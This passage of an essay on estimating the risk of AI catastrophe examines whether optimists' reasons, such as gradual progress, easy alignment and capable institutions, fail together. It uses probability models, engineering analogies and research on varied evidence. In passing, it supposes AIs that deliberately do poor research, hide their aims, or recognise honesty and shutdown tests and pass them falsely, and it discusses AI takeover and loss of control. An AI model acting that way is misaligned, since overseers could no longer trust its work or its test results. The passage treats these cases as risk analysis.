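The optimists in the previous sections give similar reasons, but their estimates do not all depend on the same premise. The table shows which premise matters most for each estimate. The estimates use different definitions of catastrophe and cover different periods, so we can't use them to rank people by optimism.

| Case | Reasons | Estimate | Premise whose removal raises it most |
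|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist of Cappelen and colleagues | Two plateaus, alignment and oversight, at 50% each | 6.25% | Any of the four: 12.5% without it |
| Christiano, 2019 | Five saving throws | 10% of the future's value | No single one: about 21% without one of three equal throws |
| Shah, 2019 | Warning signs, careful developers, understandable AI, doubts about the classic arguments | 10% | Gradual progress: 70% without it |
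| Median sceptic of Rosenberg and colleagues | Slow change, few dangerous goals, difficulty of killing everyone, society's response | About 0.1% | People learn from early disasters: 1.3% after two deadly AI events |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow adoption, limits on AI's advantage over people, ordinary safety practice | None | Limits on AI's advantage over people: no figure |
| Belrose and Pope | Developers can alter and test AI, which learns human values early | About 1% | Future AI resembles today's: perhaps 15% without it, borrowing Greenblatt's figure |
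| Reader who gives each of Grace's three steps 50% | Gaps in the argument for catastrophe | 15.6% | Little danger from other sources: 37.5% if that danger is 30% instead of 5% |

Slow or gradual progress supports more of these cases than any other premise does. It supports Shah's estimate, Belrose and Pope's estimate, and at least one of Christiano's saving throws. If progress turns out to be fast, how much the case for optimism weakens depends on which other reasons would also fail.

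### The reasons in pairs

Slow progress and adaptable institutions are reasons for optimism that tend to fail together. Laws, safety tests and international agreements take time, so institutions are less likely to adapt soon enough if progress is fast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately.

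Institutions can also affect the speed of progress. Christiano's latest estimate of the risk over the next year already allows for some chance that people will slow down, since he put the risk significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more pessimistic, and thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless people substantially slow down the AI companies. Someone who expects such a slowdown to succeed can't count slow progress and capable institutions as two separate reasons, since the first would be a result of the second.

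Whether slow progress fits with easy alignment depends on why progress is slow. If the cause is a shortage of computing power or cautious customers, developers will still be building familiar systems, and the good behaviour of today's models remains relevant. If current methods cannot produce much more capable AI, the systems that eventually become dangerous will work differently, and we know much less about how to align them. Doubts about current methods are common. Only 27% of respondents to Field's survey agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AI better at science than the best human scientists.

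Suppose we put the risk at 10% before looking at how today's models behave, and their good behaviour lowers our estimate to 2% for AI of the same kind. An optimist who is 80% sure that dangerous AI will be of a different kind gets 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. One who gives this only a 20% chance gets 3.6%. The first optimist may still be right that dangerous AI is far off, but today's models give them little reason for optimism.

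Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, holds a more consistent combination of views in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large computing systems. This will make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the models dramatically different in nature. If so, much of what researchers learn about today's models should apply to the next ones, but much less of it would apply to a general superintelligence later built on a new idea.

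Easy alignment and weak pressure to seek power both depend on what goals AI systems acquire. If the systems acquire no goals of their own, they have none that could conflict with ours and no reason to want power. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on this idea. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us all.

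A researcher known as davidad relies on the opposite premise, that AI systems will have goals and that these will tend to be good. Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* gives davidad's estimate of the probability of doom as 5%, after successive leading models did surprisingly well on questions meant to test their wisdom. davidad's optimism rests on the claim that goodness is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that very different minds would learn in much the same way. Good AIs would then have enough in common to form a defensive coalition against rogue ones, each of which would be bad in its own way.

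Davidad's view, if right, would mean that alignment is easy, that most AIs don't want to take power from us, and that we have allies against those that do. If it is wrong, all three hopes become weaker at once, so they shouldn't count as separate reasons.

One of the two reasons can fail without the other if an AI's goals conflict with ours but are modest or short-term, like those of Grace's chess player, who cares only about winning a timed game. Alignment has then failed, but we may still be safe because the AI seeks little power. Having both reasons strengthens the case for optimism only to the extent that such cases are likely.

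The failure of one reason can also make another more likely to hold, as with Christiano's saving throws. In their debate, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discuss whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement. It plausibly would, since a company gains little by handing its research to AIs that cheat or deliberately do poor work. But AIs that did the research well and hid their other aims would cause no such delay. Success in alignment can even do some harm, because years of good behaviour by AIs might persuade governments that they need no safeguards.

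### One cause behind four reasons

Grossi's correction connected two layers of protection, but a single cause can make all of them fail together. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. A nuclear power station has several emergency generators so that the operators can cool the reactors even if one generator breaks down. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled almost all of them at once. An engineer who had only multiplied the generators' individual failure rates would have thought this practically impossible.

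Engineers can allow for such events with the beta-factor model. In this model, β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables the others too. If each of two generators fails with probability q, both fail with a probability of about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, the probability that both generators fail is 0.108%, about eleven times the 0.01% we would get by treating them as independent. A third generator of the same kind would help very little, because the shared cause accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that probability and would disable the third generator too.

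Reasons for optimism can share a cause in the same way. Suppose gradual progress has a 90% chance. Four reasons each have a 70% chance of holding if progress is gradual, but only a 10% chance if it is not. Suppose also that they are independent once we know which kind of progress we have, and that catastrophe happens if and only if all four fail. The risk is then:

0.9 × 0.3⁴ + 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0073 + 0.0656 = 0.0729

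The chance that all four reasons fail is about 7.3%. Each reason has an overall chance of holding of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 64%. Someone who knew only this 64% figure and assumed that the reasons were independent would calculate 0.36⁴, or 1.7%, which is less than a quarter of the right answer.

The 7.3% risk depends most on the premise that progress is gradual, which is not one of the four reasons. The case in which progress is not gradual is only 10% likely but accounts for nine tenths of the risk. If we learn that one of the four reasons has failed, the risk rises to about 20%. If we learn that progress is not gradual, it rises to 66%, close to the 70% that Shah gave for discontinuous progress.

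Each failure makes gradual progress less likely, and so makes the remaining reasons more likely to fail too:

| Reasons known to have failed | Chance that progress is gradual | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if the reasons were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 13% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 36% |

Adding more reasons that depend on gradual progress helps surprisingly little. Doubling their number from four to eight lowers the risk only from 7.3% to 4.3%. Adding just one reason to the original four would lower it to 3.6%, if that reason had a 50% chance of holding whether or not progress is gradual. An optimist who wants a more secure estimate should therefore look for reasons that would hold even if progress jumped suddenly. A solution to alignment that researchers work out on paper in advance, one of Christiano's saving throws, might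 be such a reason.

All these figures are invented, and 10% may be too low for some of the reasons. For example, weak power-seeking might be just as likely at any speed of progress. If one of the four reasons had a 70% chance in both cases, the risk would fall to 2.9%. Shah's 70% for a discontinuous world suggests he would not accept such a large reduction.

### Reasons that exclude each other

Gowers's old argument and davidad's claim can't both be right about the same AI systems, because a system without wants can't want what is good. Yet conflicting reasons can protect an optimist better than compatible ones. If either A or B would be enough to prevent catastrophe, then

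P(neither holds) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A and B)

Suppose A has a 50% chance and B has a 40% chance. The probability that neither holds depends on how much they overlap:

| Relation between the reasons | Chance that neither holds | Chance that neither holds once we know A is false |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 10% | 20% |
| They are independent | 30% | 60% |
| B holds only if A does | 50% | 100% |

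If the reasons exclude each other, B holds only in cases where A fails, which are the cases where an optimist needs it. Refuting A then raises the probability of B from 40% to 80%. If B holds only when A does, B can't support optimism when A fails, and refuting A refutes both.

The calculation requires each reason to be sufficient on its own. Gowers's old argument doesn't meet this requirement, because a terrorist could still use an AI that has no goals. The probabilities of reasons that exclude each other also can't add up to more than 100%, so it's a mistake to be 70% sure that AI will never have goals and 60% sure that it will have good ones. People can easily miss this mistake if they consider each reason separately.

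### When optimists disagree with one another

The same arithmetic applies when different people hold the conflicting reasons. If one optimist thinks AI will remain a tool and another thinks it will become wise, a listener can give some weight to both views. But when people agree on a conclusion and reject one another's reasons for it, they may have chosen the conclusion before the reasons.

Agreement among optimists is evidence that AI is safe only to the extent that they would have been less likely to call it safe if it were dangerous. Suppose a listener puts the risk at 20% and then hears five optimists call AI safe. Each was twice as likely to say so if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. If the five judged independently, the odds of safety rise by a factor of 32, from 4 to 1 to 128 to 1, and the risk falls to 0.8%. If four of them repeated the fifth's judgment, the odds only double, to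 8 to 1, and the risk falls to 11%. If all five would have called AI safe whatever the facts, the risk stays at 20%. The variety of their reasons is some evidence that they didn't copy one another, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking.

Gowers admits to having partly resisted thinking about the risk, out of worry that it would bring unwanted moral responsibilities. Gowers now calls those earlier objections "layer-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. After reading more, Gowers takes the risk more seriously but is too uncertain to defend a particular position. Someone who was only rationalising would more likely have moved on to a new objection instead.

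Pessimists disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and they can also have motives for their view. Anyone who sees the variety of optimists' reasons as a sign of rationalisation should be equally suspicious of pessimists.

Many optimists may also be relying on only a few separate judgments. The beliefs of the experts in Field's survey formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a mere tool and trust that it can be switched off. Those in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that develops drives for self-preservation and control, and they think catastrophic risks deserve researchers' attention. Forty people who share the first outlook provide much less evidence than forty who reached the same conclusion independently.

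People in the first cluster also tended to want very advanced AI sooner. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The average was 3.4 among those who wanted developers to build very advanced AI soon and 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. Confidence that AI can be turned off may have made people keener on the technology, or enthusiasm for the technology may have made them more confident, and the correlation is compatible with both.

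The two outlooks overlap, however. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Differences between professions suggest that trust in human control matters more to many optimists than doubt about power-seeking. Safety researchers and people in industry gave similar average ratings (3.71 and 3.36) to the statement that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. They differed much more on whether we can always turn AIs off, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and people in industry 2.71. The comparison is tentative because these groups made up only about 9% and 16% of the sample, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

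The survey's results on instrumental convergence are inconsistent. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. But in the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. On either figure, most respondents probably had not examined the main argument for power-seeking in any depth.

The least concerned participants knew the fewest such concepts, so their optimism, though it may be justified, is weak evidence that the argument fails. The sceptical forecasters' low estimates are better evidence, because those forecasters had studied the arguments at length. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the shares may not be typical of the profession.

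### Giving up slow progress

People who change their minds about the speed of progress provide a more direct test of how the reasons depend on one another. Many did so in November 2026, and Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) how a single METR report led many of them to reconsider their timelines. Their earlier forecasts were therefore probably not independent.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, was one of those who changed their minds that month. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, AIs will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. He expects AI to make similar progress in AI research because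 researchers can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient, much as mathematicians can check a proof.

Patel kept some of the observations behind the old forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still considers AIs worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but it can't replace Patel's video editor. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. Patel still thinks so, but no longer sees it as a reason to expect slow progress, because AIs that are good at AI research could help remove the weakness.

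Cindy Wu objected to this step, arguing that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that AIs can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. If Wu is right, part of the case for slow progress still holds.

Patel's change of mind was about when superintelligence will arrive. An earlier date doesn't in itself make AI harder to align or more likely to seek power, but it does leave institutions less time. Patel's account of the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil reflects this, as both reportedly agreed that civilisation needs a plan that makes sense, and that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is necessary. People who expect fast progress can still hope that institutions will adapt, but they can't assume this will happen without urgent effort.

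Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has given up less of the case for slow progress. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu first discussed the claim that human-level AI would take another three decades. In the November debate, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AIs would start improving AI research so fast that a decade of progress might take six months. Kokotajlo considered such an intelligence explosion more than 50% likely.

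This difference is too small to explain why Kokotajlo expects AI to take over within a few years and Erdil does not. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 60% and the chance of losing control at 50%. If people can lose control only through an explosion, he must think an explosion would lead to loss of control about 83% of the time. If Erdil accepted that 83% but gave an explosion a 20% chance, he would put the chance of losing control at about 17%. To get down to 2%, he would have to think an explosion would lead to loss of control only 10% of the time. A very low estimate therefore needs a second reason that holds even if progress is fast.

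The other main disagreement in the debate was about such a reason. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat us, and how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Erdil has argued before that safety work will probably succeed, so Erdil could lose confidence in slow progress without becoming a pessimist. But an intelligence explosion could quickly produce systems very unlike today's, and the niceness of current models would then be much weaker evidence of how the new systems would treat us.

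## One well-supported premise against many weak arguments

Alignment may be easy and AI progress may be slow, but we have to rely on arguments to judge how likely either is. An optimist may have one very good argument or a dozen poor ones. If the dozen all come from the same source, together they may be little stronger than one of them alone.

### Sinick's six weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2013 that we should rely on many independent weak arguments. He used to look for a single relatively strong argument on each important question, including whether donors should pay for work on AI risk. To answer that last question, he needed to know what kind of AI people would build by default, and his view kept changing as new evidence came in. He noticed that some people's opinions held up better than his, although he had thought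 several of their arguments too weak to mention.

His main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings. He gives six arguments for it:

- Graduates in subjects such as engineering, computer science and economics earn the most.
- Finance and software engineering pay well and require quantitative skills.
- Quantitative courses attract intelligent students, so the degree suggests to employers that a graduate is intelligent.
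- Quantitative subjects have more objective measures of success, so students can test their beliefs better and become more capable in general.
- Most people believe that these degrees pay.
- Sinick knows many clever people who enjoy attacking common beliefs, and none of them has attacked this one.

Each argument has an obvious weakness. For instance, the best-paid graduates may have been more able to begin with. Sinick supposes that each argument has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. He settles on roughly 90% confidence because some objections overlap. For example, hard courses lower students' grades, which counts against two of the arguments.

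The arguments overlap too. Sinick admits that the common belief probably comes from the same correlation between degrees and earnings, and his friends' silence matters only because the belief is common. Counting these three arguments as one leaves four in total, and the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. But this calculation gives only the chance that at least one argument holds, and one weak argument doesn't prove the claim even if it holds. By contrast, a single layer of protection against AI catastrophe is enough for survival if it holds.

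Readers objected that we can easily invent weak arguments for a conclusion we like, whereas wanting an argument to be true does little to make it rigorous. The arguments we hear are also one-sided. Someone who lives among supporters of one party, for example, will hear many weak arguments for its policies and few against them. That person may do better to compare the best argument on each side than to count arguments.

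Sinick accepted that one-sided exposure and hidden dependence are serious problems, and gave an example. An investor likes a company because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, impressive people are joining it, and the business looks good on its merits. A bubble could explain all four observations. The sector is growing because of the bubble, the colleagues haven't recognised it, the impressive people are following everyone else, and the general excitement has biased the investor's own judgment.

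His remedy was to list arguments on both sides, ask opponents for theirs when the stakes are high, and keep looking for strong arguments. The discussion also produced a way to limit motivated reasoning, in which a person considers what the world would look like if the claim were true, makes four to eight independent predictions, and only then checks them. Any failed prediction then counts against the claim, whereas someone who collects arguments afterwards can leave out the evidence that doesn't fit.

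### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky draws a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, we put everything into one model, make our best guess at each step and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, we look at a question from several perspectives and limit the influence of each according to its robustness, which roughly means how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and thought.

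Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then discounts both estimates for possible errors. In Karnofsky's example, the discounts leave a quarter of the vaccination charity's estimate but only one part in 8,000 of the space charity's. The space charity still wins if its estimate before discounting was more than 2,000 times as high, which is quite possible for a guess about the distant future. A cluster thinker gives that guess little weight however large it is, and chooses the vaccination charity because of its better evidence and the track record of similar charities.

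Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not to correct beliefs. A donor can choose the vaccination charity without deciding how likely space colonisation is. This makes the method less useful for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, where we want to know the probability itself. Karnofsky also notes that cluster thinking does not turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. A sceptic who gives little weight to the arguments for catastrophe still needs another reason to put the risk at 0.1%, such as the sceptical forecasters' belief that the world usually changes slowly.

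Karnofsky lets a single chain of reasoning dominate if it is robust enough, as in some engineering, or if people have investigated every step so thoroughly that they have little left to learn. He at first dismissed some arguments about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later found that their supporters had researched them much better than he thought. Distrust of long arguments is therefore a good starting point, but it should weaken when people have researched the argument thoroughly.

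Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, writes in *Magnitude from Multitude*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, that both approaches aim to reduce the likelihood of failure. One uses a single argument that is unlikely to be wrong, and the other uses several weaker arguments that are unlikely to all fail at once.

### What the arguments are worth

Bayes' theorem lets us compare the two in the same units. The strength of an argument, L, is how many times more likely we would be to come across it if the claim were true than if it were false. Then:

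odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ …

We can multiply like this only if the arguments are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose someone starts with even odds that AI is safe:

| Arguments for safety | Odds of safety | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent arguments that each double the odds | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| One argument worth 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Five arguments from one source, each adding a fifth to the odds after the first has doubled them | about 4 to 1 | 81% |
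| Five arguments from one source, the last four only repeating the first | 2 to 1 | 67% |

So five weak arguments can be slightly better or far worse than one strong argument. If they are independent, they also hold up better under criticism. Losing one of the five lowers the probability from 97% to 94%, while losing the single strong argument returns it to 50%.

A shared source also limits how much evidence any number of arguments can provide. Suppose that even if AI were dangerous, there is a 10% chance that something like Sinick's bubble would have produced every reassuring argument we have heard. The arguments are then at least 10% likely if AI is dangerous and at most 100% likely if it is safe, so together they can raise the odds of safety by a factor of ten at most. Starting from even odds, a hundred such arguments could raise the probability of safety to no more than 91%.

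This limit matters for very low estimates. Lowering the risk from 10% to 1% means raising the odds of safety from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. Four independent arguments that each double the odds would be more than enough. But if there is a 10% chance that one misleading source produced all the arguments, adding more of them can't lower the risk that far.

### The chance that a strong argument is flawed

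A single strong argument has a similar limit. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), an expert who calculates a risk gives us only the risk if the argument is sound. The formula for the removal test then applies, with S, the soundness of the argument, in place of a reason for optimism:

P(C) = P(S) P(C|S) + P(not S) P(C|not S)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were flawed:

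0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, since even an argument that put the risk at zero would leave ten in a million.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws also occur in physics. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials.

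Despite such failures, experts sometimes give extraordinarily low probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroys the Earth. The collider may well be safe, but nobody can be that sure that their reasoning contains no mistake.

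Estimates of AI risk are much higher than this, but the arguments behind them are also much less reliable than physics. Suppose an argument puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and the risk would be 10% if the argument were flawed:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.1% |

A 10% chance of a flaw seems modest for an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet, but even that makes the risk 11 times as high. It wouldn't raise the estimate much for an optimist who puts the risk at 10%, unless a flaw would mean a much higher risk.

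The correction also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. If their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave the risk at 10%, they can't consistently put the overall risk above 91%. To reach Yampolskiy's 99%, they would need to put the chance of a flaw at about 1.1% or less.

### When a second argument helps

A second argument can support a conclusion even if the first is flawed. Mangano and Steven Giddings used three arguments in their safety analysis of the collider. Well-supported physics implies that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that behaved the same way. Even if the black holes were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.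 Ord and colleagues approve of this structure because each argument matters most when the ones before it are wrong.

Suppose we add a second argument to the earlier example, also with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk falls from 11 in a million to just over one in a million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that ruins both arguments, the risk is about two in a million, half of it due to the shared mistake.

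Whether arguments share a flaw depends partly on where the flaw is. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in a calculation, in the model behind it and in the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Kelvin's colleagues could have checked his arithmetic many times without finding the problem, because nobody knew then that radioactivity heats the Earth. They would have needed evidence that did not depend on his theory of how the Earth cools.

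Optimists about AI are in a similar position if all their arguments assume gradual progress. Even if ten researchers confirmed that developers would notice early warning signs when progress is gradual, they would have learned nothing about a sudden jump.

### Whether varied evidence is always better

Many philosophers have held that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence does. They call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis has exceptions.

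In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random results, and we don't know which. Suppose we have two positive results for a hypothesis. They could come from one instrument used twice or from two independent instruments. Write r for the chance that an instrument is reliable and a for the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive result. Two instruments are better only if

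2(1 − r)(1 − a) < 1

If each instrument has a 30% chance of being reliable, and unreliable instruments give positive results by chance 10% of the time, two positive results from the same instrument raise the odds of the hypothesis by a factor of about 44. One positive result from each of two instruments raises them by a factor of about 28. The single instrument provides stronger evidence here because an unreliable one would rarely give two positive results, so it is probably reliable. If unreliable instruments gave positive results half the time, two instruments would provide stronger evidence, raising the odds by a factor of 3.4 rather than 2.7.

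By the same reasoning, two reassuring reports from a safety auditor who is seldom reassuring could be worth more than one such report from each of two auditors like that. The opposite is true of an auditor who is always reassuring. Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive result from a doubtful instrument, testing a different prediction of the hypothesis, can even lower our confidence in the hypothesis.

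Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and otherwise gives a positive result 90% of the time, whether or not the prediction it tests is true. It tests two predictions, each 30% likely to come true if the hypothesis is right and 10% likely if it is wrong. Starting from even odds, the first positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 51.3%, and the second lowers it to 50.6%, because two positive results mostly suggest that the instrument is unreliable. The drop is small, but even ten more positive results would not make a good case for the hypothesis.

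Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable sources give random results, because many are biased in one direction. A biased source that has given one positive report will give another whatever the truth is, so a second report from it on the same point adds nothing. The 67% in the table of arguments for safety comes from this case. With biased sources, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds after all when we compare fully independent sources with fully dependent ones, but Claveau found that a partial increase in independence can still weaken the support.

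In Claveau's model, this happens only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable, which suggested that the thesis might be safe for reasonably trustworthy sources. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, extended the model and found exceptions even when the sources are probably reliable. They distinguish between sources that can be unreliable for different reasons and sources that test different aspects of a hypothesis. Fully separate reliability always gave stronger support than fully shared reliability, but testing different aspects did not always give stronger support. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

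In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider sources that are biased but still partly responsive to the truth. A commercially sponsored study, for example, may favour the sponsor's drug without always reporting that it works. Like Bovens and Hartmann, they find cases in which repeating a study is better than varying it, but for a different reason. Two positive results from the same biased source can be good evidence if it would seldom have given them were the hypothesis false. In *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, Landes and Destercke (2025) found that the thesis also fails when we use ranges of probabilities instead of exact figures.

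We still have to ask where arguments come from before counting them. The exceptions arise because repeated evidence can tell us something about its source, and we have to know a good deal about the source to recognise them. The more useful result for an optimist is that sources help most when they would go wrong for different reasons. A company's tests of honesty, obedience and willingness to shut down cover three aspects of safety, but a model that recognises tests could pass all three. Evidence from the model's internal workings could fail too, but probably not for that reason.

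### How people judge a mixed list

Even if weak arguments add support to a strong one, people may not treat them that way. Obermaier and Koch tested this in *The paradox of argument strength* with four experiments of 118 to 172 participants each. Participants read a message that argued for a project or a health check using a strong argument, weaker ones or both, and then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

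| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderately strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Renovation of a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Annual health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Renovation of a cultural centre | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |

For the health check, the strong argument was that it could detect heart disease early. The weak ones included a free video about cholesterol and a chance to escape the daily routine. Including the weak arguments made people like the proposal less, apparently because they averaged the strength of the arguments instead of summing it. Including moderately strong arguments, such as advice on diet, made people like it more. In the cultural centre study, the researchers meant the extra arguments to be weak, but participants rated them close to the middle of the scale.

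These experiments describe how people judge but don't establish how they should. A health check that detects heart disease is no less useful because it comes with a free video. An argument with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1 should still raise the odds from 20 to 1 to 22 to 1. Readers can reasonably lower their opinion if they conclude that the author has nothing better to offer, but that is a judgment about the author.

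The groups had 36 to 62 members, and in two of the studies many were students. None of the topics was AI, but the effect could still distort the AI debate in both directions. A critic can make an optimist's case look bad by attacking its weakest argument, and an optimist can do the same to a long list of dangers. An optimist who gives only one reason in an interview may be avoiding this effect. Karnofsky explains such answers differently, saying that people who weigh many perspectives find it hard to describe them all and mention just one.

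### When to rely on one premise

We can be very confident in a single premise if we can test it directly, many times, in the conditions where we will rely on it. The chance of winning a lottery can be far below one in a million, and we can trust that figure because we know how the draw works and can check the calculation against many past draws. The calculation is better evidence that a ticket will lose than any number of stories about people who never won.

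We also need to know the conditions in which the premise holds. The designers of Castle Bravo had a well-tested theory but applied it with an incomplete model. The shutdown experiments that Thorstad discusses are also a direct test, but only of today's models solving mathematics problems.

One moderately good premise is better than a long list of arguments if someone chose the arguments to support a conclusion, or if they all repeat one source. A list is better if its arguments rest on different evidence, opponents had a chance to add to it, and no single argument has passed a test in the conditions that matter.

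Optimists about AI are mostly in this last situation. Their tests are informative about the next few years, when systems will probably resemble today's, so one premise may justify a fairly low estimate of risk for that period. To justify a low estimate for the rest of the century, a single premise would have to hold for systems nobody has built. Relying on several arguments that could fail for different reasons would be safer, but optimists still have to show that their arguments are independent in this way.

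### The same discount for both sides

In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner ignores long lists of dangers because anyone can answer them with equally long lists of reasons for hope. Most of the weak arguments amount to the claim that AI will be powerful and that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Zoellner considers most of them restatements of one another, and so counts them together as one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds of catastrophe.

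Zoellner starts from a prediction market that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 13%, and writes that the extra bit raises this to 30%. The correct figure is 23%, because one bit doubles the odds from 13:87 to 26:87. Reaching 30% would take about one and a half bits.

Commenters replied that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on treating both sides alike. Four independent arguments that each doubled the odds would together provide four bits of evidence.

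| Weak arguments for catastrophe | Weak arguments for safety | Risk, starting from 13% |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | None | 23% |
| One bit | One bit | 13% |
| One bit | Four bits | 1.8% |
| Four bits | One bit | 54% |
| Four bits | Four bits | 13% |

A reader who treats the pessimists' arguments as one and the optimists' as four independent ones can put the chance of catastrophe below 2% without any strong evidence. The opposite bias produces an estimate above 50%. One commenter made a similar mistake by assuming dozens of independent ways for AI to cause a mass extinction, each about 10% likely, which brings the total above 99%. Someone replied that there are also dozens of ways AI could prevent one.

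Both lists should be given less weight, each according to how much its items have in common. Another commenter complained that many arguments for catastrophe rest on the same picture of AI as an agent that maximises some value. If that picture is wrong, those arguments all fail together. Optimists have the same problem if they count slow progress, early warning signs and capable institutions as three separate pieces of evidence.

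Zoellner goes too far in ignoring long lists completely. A long list may contain one strong argument, even though the number of items shouldn't impress us. The same is true of Grace's sixteen gaps.

The starting point, the market's 13%, may be too low because people who bet on extinction can't collect if they are right, although Zoellner answers that surveys of experts give similar figures. The bettors had also probably heard most of the arguments already. Zoellner assumes for the sake of argument that they had not, and an optimist who lowers the 13% because of well-known reasons for hope makes the same assumption.

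Undercutting arguments such as Grace's and Thorstad's, however many there are, can only cancel the extra bit of evidence and lower the estimated risk from 23% back to 13%. To go lower, an optimist needs evidence of safety that the 13% doesn't already include.
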